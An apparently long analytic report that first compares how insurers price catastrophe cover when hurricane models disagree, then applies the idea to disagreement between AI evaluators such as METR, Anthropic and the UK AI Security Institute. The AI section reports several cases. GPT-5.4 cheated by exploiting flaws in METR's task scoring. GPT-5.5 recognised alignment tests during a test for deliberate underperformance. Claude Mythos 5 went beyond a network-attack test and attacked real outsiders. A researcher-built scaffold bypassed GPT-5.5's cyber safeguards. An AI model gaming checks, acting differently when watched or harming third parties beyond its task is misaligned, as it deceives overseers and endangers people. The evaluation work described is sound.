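E is the expected loss on the contract, averaged over all the models. Z₀ is the capital the insurer holds without the contract, Z₁ is the capital it needs with it, and y is the yearly cost of holding a dollar of capital. The extremes of the range matter only for capital, which follows this rule:

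Z = min { x : α · max P_m(L > x) + (1 − α) · min P_m(L > x) ≤ κ }

Here x is a possible amount of capital, P_m(L > x) is model m's probability that the year's losses L exceed it, and κ is again the highest chance of ruin the insurer accepts. For each x, the insurer multiplies the highest probability from any model by α and the lowest by 1 − α, then adds the two. It holds the smallest x for which the total is at most κ. If α is 1, only the most pessimistic model counts, and if α is 0, only the most optimistic.

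The number α describes how much the insurer dislikes ambiguity, separately from its beliefs about which model is right. When the models lie symmetrically around a central one, their disagreement does not increase the capital an insurer with an α of 0.5 holds. For example, suppose the models agree on how much losses vary from year to year but put the average yearly loss anywhere from $50 million to $150 million. Under Dietz and Walker's pricing formula for this case, disagreement adds $25 million to the insurer's capital if α is 0.75 and $50 million if α is 1.

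That pricing formula averages the two extreme models' losses, while the general rule averages their probabilities. This is the same difference as between severity and frequency blending, so the two versions should usually give similar results for hurricane portfolios.

### Fifteen models of hurricane activity

Dietz and Niehörster applied the rule to the Florida homes and 15 models of hurricane activity described earlier. The models did not come from rival vendors and differed only in hurricane frequency, so the test leaves out any disagreement about wind or damage. The insurer in the test had no other business.

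The 15 models, used one at a time, gave premiums from $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion. With an α of 0.5, the rule gave $11.3 billion, of which $3.8 billion was expected loss and $7.5 billion was the cost of capital. With an α of 1, the premium was $13.6 billion, still below $16.3 billion because the insurer uses the most pessimistic model only to set its capital and averages the expected loss over all 15.

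The most pessimistic model's estimate was far higher than the others, so the researchers repeated the calculation without it. The first two figures in the "All 15 models" column are calculated from the adjustments that the researchers say would raise each blend to $11.3 billion.

| Method | All 15 models ($ billion) | Without the extreme model ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency blend | about 9.8 | 9.3 | −5% |
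| Severity blend | about 10.5 | 10.1 | −3% |
| Rule with α = 0.5 | 11.3 | 10.1 | −11% |

With all 15 models, both blends gave premiums that the rule would produce only with an α below 0.5. Dietz and Niehörster conclude that blending can imply a low aversion to ambiguity, or even a liking for it. But an α of 0.5 is neutral only when the models are spread symmetrically, and one of these was very high. This puts the average below the midpoint between the extremes, whatever the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. Without that model, the severity blend was slightly above the premium for an α of 0.5. The frequency blend was still below it, but an insurer that trusted the models equally and didn't mind ambiguity would use frequency blending with equal weights. The low values of α are therefore weak evidence that insurers who blend models like ambiguity.

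The scale is still useful for showing how much more cautious one decision is than another when both use the same models. For the Texas fund's 1-in-50 loss, the four vendors' estimates run from $3.2 billion to $4.7 billion. If the rule averages losses, the fund's 2021 weights correspond to an α of 0.72, its 2025 weights to 0.15 and its 2026 weights to 0.36.

Nobody has measured what α real insurers use. Dietz and Niehörster suggest that an insurer calculate premiums for several values of α and consider which values it finds reasonable. A cautious insurer would probably choose one between 0.5 and 1. It would need to use the same value for every contract, because choosing α separately for each would amount to choosing the price. Dietz and Walker leave open whether it is rational for a company to follow such a rule, since the theory behind it concerns individuals and social planners.

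Competition may stop insurers from being as cautious as they would like. Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, simulated six insurers over 50 years, 100 times. When every insurer had to use an α of 1, they held the most capital and the fewest went bankrupt. But Bi and colleagues argue that no insurer could keep to that in a competitive market, because rivals would lower their own α and undercut it. When the insurers could choose, small ones generally chose lower values than large ones. The simulation represents ambiguity by multiplying one loss probability by different factors, so it doesn't show how insurers would respond to rival models. But it suggests that a regulator who wants insurers to hold capital against ambiguity may have to require it of all of them.

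### RMS's 13 models and how to score them

The alpha rule does not depend on which models have better evidence behind them. Vendors often try to account for this evidence by giving more weight to models that did better on past data. RMS does this with the 13 models behind its near-term hurricane rates.

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* reconstructs how RMS built the set. RMS started with two models. One predicts landfalls from the number of past landfalls, and the other predicts how many storms will form in the Atlantic and then what share will reach the United States. Adding Indian and Pacific ocean temperatures to each gave two more. RMS then made two further versions of each of these four, one in which the Atlantic can return to a quiet phase and one in which it cannot, for a total of 12. The thirteenth is the long-term rate, included for comparison.

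Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describe how RMS scores the models. Each model predicts hurricane activity in a past period, such as 1970 to 1975, using only earlier data. RMS repeats the test for many periods and turns the scores into weights. Users of the software see only the weighted average.

The three philosophers have two technical objections to these weights. The first is that there is too little data. Insurers use simulation models because the landfall record is too short for ordinary statistics, yet the weights are based on that same record. Bradley adds that the test barely separates the models, because the storms that cause the most damage are rare.

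The second objection is that the weights depend on which of many scoring rules the modeller picks. Suppose one model put the chance of a disaster at 0.5% and another put it at 2%, and the disaster happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the models score 0.990 and 0.960, where lower is better. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast probability, which gives 5.30 and 3.91. If weights are inversely proportional to scores, the second model gets 51% of the weight under the Brier score and 58% under the logarithmic one. Bayes' rule, starting from equal weights, would give it 80%.

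Some of these rules are more suitable than others. If a weight is meant to be the probability that a model is right, Bayes' rule determines how the evidence should change it. Using Bayes' rule answers much of the second objection but not the first, and it assumes that one of the models is right.

Expert judgement could replace the missing data, as it does in earthquake studies. But Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, doubts that experts who lack the evidence to give a precise probability of an earthquake can give a precise probability that a model is correct. Experts often give only a verbal judgement, and the number an analyst assigns to it is partly arbitrary. This can make the final hazard estimate too high or too low.

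### Matching the range to the stakes

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg propose using the range of models directly, with a method that the economist Brian Hill developed. They call it the confidence approach, and it works as follows:

1. The insurer arranges the probabilities it takes seriously into nested sets, each inside a wider one.
2. It gives each set a level of confidence, such as low, medium or high. A wider set deserves at least as much confidence as any set inside it, because it rules out less.
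3. It rates the stakes of the decision from 0 to 1.
4. It looks up how much confidence it requires for those stakes. This is a standing policy that reflects how cautious the insurer is.
5. It takes the narrowest set with that level of confidence and applies a decision rule to it. One such rule is to choose the option with the best expected result in the worst case. For an insurer setting a price, the worst case is the highest probability in the set.

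Their example is a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The insurer holds the full $100,000 as capital, which costs 5%, or $5,000. Ten models, ranked from best to worst score, put the chance of a strike at 0.70%, 0.71%, 0.68%, 0.74%, 0.76%, 0.61%, 0.83%, 0.86%, 0.91% and 0.92%. The insurer has low confidence in a range that covers up to four of the best models, medium confidence in one that covers five to eight, and high confidence in one that covers nine or ten.

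| Basis for the price | Range of probabilities | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (best model only) | 0.70% | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Average weighted by score | – | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence (best five) | 0.68–0.76% | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence (best nine) | 0.61–0.91% | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Weighted average, doubled for safety | – | 1.44% | $6,440 |

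This is the insurer's only contract, so it rates the stakes at 0.75. Its policy requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9, so the price is $5,760. For a minor decision, it could have used the best model alone and charged slightly less than the price based on the average.

The prices are close together because each includes $5,000 for the cost of capital. If 20 contracts shared the same capital, the price would be $970 using the weighted average, $1,010 using medium confidence and $1,690 using the doubled average. Sharing capital is safe only if one hurricane can't trigger several of the contracts.

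*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* treats the doubled price as an example of unjustified caution. The doubled price is crude, and higher than any of the ten models would support. But if all ten models share an error, the true probability could be higher than 0.92%, which would make the medium-confidence price too low.

The example also ranks the models by their scores, which the philosophers had just criticised. They reply that the method needs only the order of the models, which is less demanding than precise weights. But they doubt that hurricane scores are reliable enough even to rank the models. If one model is clearly best but the others can't be ranked reliably, they recommend adding models in order of their distance from the best one, which produces the same sets in this example. If the average has predicted better than any single model, the insurer can build the sets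 around the average instead. In each case, the range widens as the stakes rise, which gives some protection if the sets are centred in the wrong place.

Building a range outwards from a single centre is awkward when models fall into two groups, as RMS's do over whether the Atlantic can return to a quiet phase. A range centred on one group would include the other only when the stakes were high. Zanetti proposes confidence rankings with more than one centre. He would also ask experts directly how confident they are about the frequency of an earthquake, instead of multiplying together the weights they give to each part of a model. Livermore made a similar change in its second round of interviews about American nuclear sites.

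### What fixes the size of the set

A rule that uses a set of models can give almost any answer if the insurer is free to choose the set. Bradley points out that theories of decision under ambiguity give surprisingly little guidance on how large the set should be. They mostly leave open whether its size should reflect the decision-maker's attitude or the state of the evidence.

Including every candidate model would be the most cautious choice, but Bradley expects it to produce premiums and capital requirements that are not commercially viable. The insurer could instead include only models above some level of reliability, or within some distance of the best one, but it would then have to justify the cut-off. In Texas, the highest 1-in-100 loss from RMS, Impact Forecasting and Cotality is $6.3 billion. Adding Verisk raises it to $7.7 billion, so an insurer that plans for the worst model in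 its set would need 22% more capital if it included Verisk.

Bradley's answer is to divide the question in two. Scientists determine how confidence grows as the set gets wider. This depends on the weight of the evidence, meaning how much there is, how good it is and how varied its sources are. The insurer then decides how much confidence it needs, given its caution and what is at stake. If γ is that level of confidence, its capital is:

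Z = min { x : P(L > x) ≤ κ for every P in the smallest set that gives confidence γ }

The insurer now chooses two values, κ and γ. If it sets κ to 0.5% and γ to "high", it holds enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year according to every model in the high-confidence set.

Two risks with the same best estimate can therefore have different prices. Bradley compares hurricane cover in Florida with earthquake cover in Pakistan, and supposes the insurer has much less evidence about the earthquakes. The insurer needs a wider set to reach the same confidence about them, so its minimum price is higher. Better research could lower that price even if it left the best estimate unchanged. An insurer that already covers many Florida homes might still prefer the earthquake business, because the two disasters are unlikely to strike in the same year.

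The division also makes it harder for an insurer to pick the range that gives the price it wants. Roussos and colleagues suggest that the science department build the sets, senior managers rate the stakes, and the shareholders' appetite for uncertainty determine how cautious the company is. In Texas, by contrast, one committee recommended the weights after seeing each model's result.

However, scientists rarely supply a confidence ranking, and deciding where one level ends and the next begins takes judgement. In the Fort Lauderdale example, the insurer first planned to give high confidence to the range from the best eight models. The eighth was designed for another region, so the insurer decided to require nine, which raised the high-confidence price from $5,860 to $5,910. The change is small, but it was a judgement call, and another scientist might reasonably have left the eighth model out.

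### Extra models, copies and missing ones

The alpha rule depends heavily on the highest and lowest models and very little on the rest. Dietz and Niehörster removed the 15 models one at a time and found that the premium changed little unless the missing model was one of the two extremes. An insurer could therefore cut its capital by finding a reason to exclude the most pessimistic model, or justify a higher price by adding an even more pessimistic one.

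Dietz and Niehörster advise insurers to make sure they have the least and most pessimistic models, as far as these can be identified. An insurer may not know which they are before paying for the licences. It also needs the other models to estimate the expected loss. In the Florida test, the model with the lowest 1-in-200 loss had quite a high average loss, so using only the two extremes made the estimate of expected loss much too high.

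Another rule, smooth ambiguity, uses every model and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A single outlier model influences it less, but it requires a probability for each model, which brings back the problem of how to weight the models.

In the confidence approach, an outlier usually affects the decision only when the stakes are high. If the insurer adds models in order of distance, the outlier is added last, no matter how good the research behind it is. Ranked weights have the same weakness.

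Under the alpha rule, adding a copy of a model changes the average expected loss but not the capital, which is an advantage over blending. In the Fort Lauderdale example, confidence depends on the number of models, so copies can create false confidence. If the modellers added five copies of the best model, the best nine would span only 0.68% to 0.74%, and the high-confidence price would fall from $5,910 to $5,740 without any new evidence. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg acknowledge that models built on different evidence can add different amounts of confidence, but they leave this out of the example. An insurer using the method would have to judge how much evidence each model adds.

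Neither method can detect an error that every model shares. If all the models underestimate the 1-in-200 loss, even the highest estimate is too low, and setting α to 1 gives no protection beyond that estimate. Dietz and Niehörster reply that an insurer that suspects this could reasonably multiply its premium by a further safety factor. They would keep such factors for dangers outside the models and use α for disagreement between the models. They don't say how large the factor should be.

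Roussos, Bradley and Frigg reply that when the models cover only part of the uncertainty, even their full range deserves low confidence. A decision that requires high confidence then needs a wider range than any the models support. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes this kind of allowance when it takes the range containing the middle 90% of climate models' results for future warming and gives it a probability of at least 66%, rather than 90%. With many models and normally distributed errors, this allows for a shared error up to about 1.7 times as large as one model's own error.

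Insurers have to look outside the models to decide how much wider the range should be. One possible source is the broker Guy Carpenter's range for a national portfolio, which reaches 190% of the modelled figure. Applying that range to the average of the four Texas models would give a 1-in-100 loss of up to $11.8 billion, compared with $7.7 billion for the highest of the four models' estimates. The range is crude, but using it would affect the fund's capital far more than any choice of α between 0 and 1.

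## How far independent evaluators of the same AI system have disagreed

AI evaluators test what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how much risk it poses. They include METR, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also test their own systems, and outside evaluators often assess those same systems, much as several catastrophe modelling vendors model the same buildings.

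Most evaluation results are benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a system gets right. Evaluators also judge whether a system has crossed a capability threshold, a level at which the developer's safety policy calls for more precautions. They also assess risk, mostly in words. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, the main claims about misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developer did not intend) are that various harms are "low" risk or "unlikely".

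Few of these results are probabilities of loss. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. An analyst therefore can't calculate a coefficient of variation for AI risk, as one can for the Texas fund's losses. If two evaluators both call a risk "low", but one means 1 in 50 and the other means 1 in 5,000, they will appear to agree.

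When evaluators reach different conclusions, they may have run different tests, had different access to the system, or interpreted the same evidence differently. They only sometimes disagree about the system itself.

### Developers' scores beside an evaluator's

The research group Epoch AI compared published scores for eight systems from 2024 and 2025 with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The scores are percentages.

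| System | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Its test is lenient, though, because it compares each difference with a standard error of 2 to 3 points, most of which comes from having only 198 questions. The developers used the same questions, so an easy or hard selection could not have caused a gap between the two scores.

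Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. Developers may overstate their scores slightly on this test, but a difference of about one point is very small.

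### How much the set-up changes a score

Evaluators have few decisions to make when they give a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI also tried different prompts and sampling settings with one open system on the same science questions, and the system's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much across repeated runs with identical settings.

Evaluators have far more to decide when they test a system on longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, each of which a system works on in many steps. Software called a scaffold (or harness) gives the system tools and runs the commands it chooses. In 2025 results, Epoch AI reported that changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese system. Random error with 500 problems is about two points.

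Other choices mattered less in that benchmark. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for two of its systems because of technical difficulties. If a system solved 70% of those, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on the 23 missing problems. The missing problems could therefore reverse a close ranking but not produce an 11-point gap.

How an evaluator connects to a system can also change its score a great deal. Several companies may host the same open system, and Epoch AI found that some of them cut answers short or returned empty ones. One host never received the correct setting for how much reasoning the system should do, so the system scored the same at the low, medium and high settings. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that its system's score on a customer-service test differed by 23 points depending on which interface the evaluator used.

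Evaluators of the same system can also get different results because they set different limits on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a system reads and writes) it can use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI systems attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit, so evaluators who stopped at either limit would understate what the systems could do.

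A scoring decision made an even larger difference when METR tested GPT-5.4. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the system can complete with a given reliability. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the system had sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the task or its scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those successes.

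So one evaluator could have reported either of two figures from the same results, one more than twice the other. In Texas, the highest vendor's 1-in-100 loss is 1.44 times the lowest. These quantities are too different to compare closely, but the causes of the disagreement can be compared. Switching hurricane rates changed the Texas losses by 7% to 10%, much less than the gap between vendors. In the AI results, organisations running the same simple test got scores within three points of each other, while changing the scaffold moved a single system's score by up to 15 points on a more complicated test.

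### What evaluators should fix and disclose

OpenAI asks evaluators to decide first what they are claiming. An evaluator testing whether a system can do something dangerous should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could plausibly build. If the goal is to find out which of two systems is better, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds. Two evaluators with these different goals can get widely different scores for the same system even if neither has made a mistake.

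Tests of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, need a different set-up because attackers build their own tools. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute used OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, to build a scaffold that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator who only typed in the requests one at a time might have reported much stronger safeguards.

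OpenAI also wants reports to disclose the tasks, the exact system and settings, the budget, and how the evaluator tried to get the system's best performance. Evaluators should say how they checked for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, deliberate underperformance and contamination (the system had seen the answers or could look them up). Most of this resembles the checks an insurer makes before comparing two vendors' loss estimates.

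Governments have published similar advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group that began as a network of AI safety institutes, issued *Best Practice* in July 2026. The document covers tests that software marks automatically. It recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing systems, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose. It also recommends that they record the system version, hosting company, safeguards and reasoning setting, and that they tune their prompts on questions that don't count towards the final score, because tuning on the test questions may make the score too high.

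Canada's industry department, ISED, says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that almost every evaluation should include a confidence interval. A system that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The department also wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and keep some test questions private.

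Some of this advice would make evaluators agree more without making them more accurate. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its systems through Codex. The network advises them to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. Both are sensible ways to catch a faulty set-up, but an evaluator that keeps looking for bugs until its score matches the developer's has not produced a fully independent score.

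The guidance also leaves out the hardest cases. The network's document covers neither tests of how a system tends to behave nor how to interpret results. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to multi-step tasks, where the scaffold matters most. OpenAI says its advice does not settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest public record of two bodies judging the risk from the same AI systems comes from Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them. In the first review, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two Claude systems posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covered the danger that AI might automate research. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report received two reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes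 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (METR, 2026).

| METR's review | Anthropic's rating of the risk | What METR saw | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low | Drafts with and without redactions, other materials | Agreed it was low, but disagreed about misaligned reasoning that might go undetected |
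| May 2026, automated research | Very low | Some non-public materials | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Anthropic's internal report only | Agreed, mainly because the systems' capabilities were limited |
| November 2026, automated research | Low | Private report, internal data, staff interviews | Agreed, but the systems had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

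In May 2026 METR rejected Anthropic's argument for the rating, but it never concluded that the risk was high. It objected that surveys of staff are hard to calibrate, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has since raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low", and its best tests of that risk had become too easy to be informative.

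The published documents probably show less disagreement than there was, because the final versions leave out disagreements that Anthropic and METR settled along the way. METR (2026) updated its May review to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make to its report. Anthropic also sent its reviewers a revised version of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) wrote a second review.

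The terms of access also varied. For the October 2026 review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They call their review relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a view that outside readers could not have reached from the public report alone.

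An evaluator's access to a system can affect how even a single test is interpreted. In a test for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly, which would be reassuring if the answers were the only evidence. The evaluator, Apollo Research, could also read the system's reasoning. According to OpenAI, Apollo found signs in 52% of the samples that GPT-5.5 had recognised a test of its alignment.

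METR also compared companies with one another in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Measuring disagreement between evaluators would instead require several evaluators to assess the same company with equal access.

### Had Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

METR and Anthropic came closest to disagreeing about a number when they estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its systems. The company's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives most of the figures:

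| Source | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Under 2 |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just under 2, and plausibly above it |
| METR, from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR, from an index of benchmark scores, October | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same index with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Most of METR's team, October | About 2 |

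METR objected that the public report understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The central estimates were almost identical, and the dispute was mostly about how to describe a number just below a threshold. It resembles the vendors' argument over whether Katrina was a tail event.

The uncertainty around the estimate was far larger than the gap between METR's and Anthropic's figures, so the gap would have been a badly misleading measure of what was unknown. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for error in each system's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous, and said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it.

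The two organisations also relied on much of the same evidence. The index was Anthropic's version of one designed by Epoch AI, and METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews without trying the unreleased systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

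Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, that someone looking only at publicly released systems could argue for a single jump in capability with no lasting change in pace. Including the latest internal systems raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to defend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help competitors, so outsiders still can't check the strongest part of the case.

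Other figures for the "speed-up" measure different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal system made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to write may still have to wait for a long training run. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's own, narrower finding covered well-specified tasks and compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

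Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted findings, read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

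On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future systems, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The filing ended the disagreement about whether the threshold had been met but left open how much AI had already sped up the work. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

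### The British tests of Claude Mythos 5

In another case, both parties accepted the facts and had to interpret them. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic system, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the system went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%.

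The set-up clearly contributed to the attacks on outsiders. The institute had deliberately given the system internet access, as it normally did then but no longer does, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release systems were off. An evaluator who ran the same exercise without internet access would have recorded no such attacks, and the two evaluators would have seemed to disagree about how safe the system was.

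But the set-up doesn't explain why the system used its access that way. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the system that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations at the same time, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic had previously given a milder explanation of incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's account of a letter to Congress, which the company later walked back, that attributed such incidents to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. A developer can fix a misconfigured test quickly, but a system that attacks outsiders when it has the chance needs different training.

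### What keeps the risk low

METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but disagreed about the reasons for it, and this is the clearest dispute about the systems themselves. Anthropic argued that misalignment risk was low in August 2026 because its systems were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody had noticed, and because safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the rating mainly because the systems' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

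The reasons for the rating matter more than the rating itself if the next system is much more capable. The main protection would then weaken on METR's account, while on Anthropic's account the training and safeguards would still provide some protection. Two catastrophe models can likewise produce similar total losses for different reasons, because milder winds in one model can be offset by heavier damage.

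Anthropic's argument about unnoticed misalignment also depends on how well separate pieces of evidence combine. According to the contents list of its *Risk Report*, experience with earlier systems and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". The report concludes from all four together that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

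Four moderately reassuring results can together be strongly reassuring if they would fail for different reasons. But if a system could hide its aims from all of Anthropic's tests in the same way, the four together would be little more reassuring than the best of them alone. Anthropic and METR could both calculate how reassuring the combined results are if the claims came with probabilities and an estimate of how much they depend on one another. When the claims are stated only in words, two reviewers can accept all four and still disagree about the conclusion.

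## Whether disagreement among AI evaluators could show what is not known

Insurers have few extreme hurricanes to check their models against, and AI evaluators have no record of AI catastrophes. An evaluator who puts the yearly chance of such a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 can't compare that figure with past losses. But if several evaluators study the same system separately and their answers are far apart, the evidence hasn't settled the question. Disagreement may therefore be the best available sign of ignorance. Measuring it would take little extra work, mostly to make the answers comparable, because several organisations already test the leading systems. This argument is inferred from how insurers use rival catastrophe models, so it depends on how closely AI evaluators resemble the vendors of those models.

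Disagreement has already exposed one open question. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a British test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic investigated separately. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found it the most aggressive system tested but disagreed about why newer systems behaved better. The newer systems might have been better trained, or they might have been more aware of being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if training explains it, but may not if awareness does. Attack rates alone would not have revealed this disagreement, because it was about the cause of the improvement.

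For insurers, the spread in model results is informative if the models estimate the same quantity for the same buildings, make at least partly independent errors, and together cover the plausible answers. Insurers also need some records of actual losses to check the models against.

### A common quantity and equal access

AI evaluators mostly publish scores and verbal ratings rather than probabilities of loss, but agreeing on a common quantity to estimate is probably the easiest condition for them to meet. For example, they could all estimate how often a system would take over a specified computer network within a fixed budget. Many of the verbal ratings concern the chance that a system would do such a thing unprompted in real use, which is harder to define.

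Equal access is harder to arrange for AI evaluators. Aon ran all four Texas models on the same list of buildings, but an AI developer decides who tests an unreleased system and what the testers can see. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Access can also vary within a single study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four systems would sabotage safety research. The researchers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's systems but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

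Deeper access can make an evaluator less independent. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from Transluce, an outside research group, will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. They may well find faults that nobody could see from outside. But if they agree with OpenAI, that will be weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion using tests they designed themselves.

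### Automated graders that make the same mistakes

Evaluators that use the same benchmark share any mistakes in its questions or answer key, much as vendors share the gaps in the hurricane record. Evaluators also share automated graders. These are language models (AI systems that read and write text), which evaluators use because people are too slow to mark thousands of long answers. Graders from different companies might seem to give independent opinions.

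Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption by counting how often two language models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Data set | Language models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for these connections. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

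Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six others 36 of them did. If the key was wrong on those questions, an evaluator who relied on it would have marked correct answers as wrong.

A grader that shares a system's mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders therefore overrated systems less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The graders underrated more accurate systems, because a grader marks a correct answer as wrong when it gets the question wrong itself.

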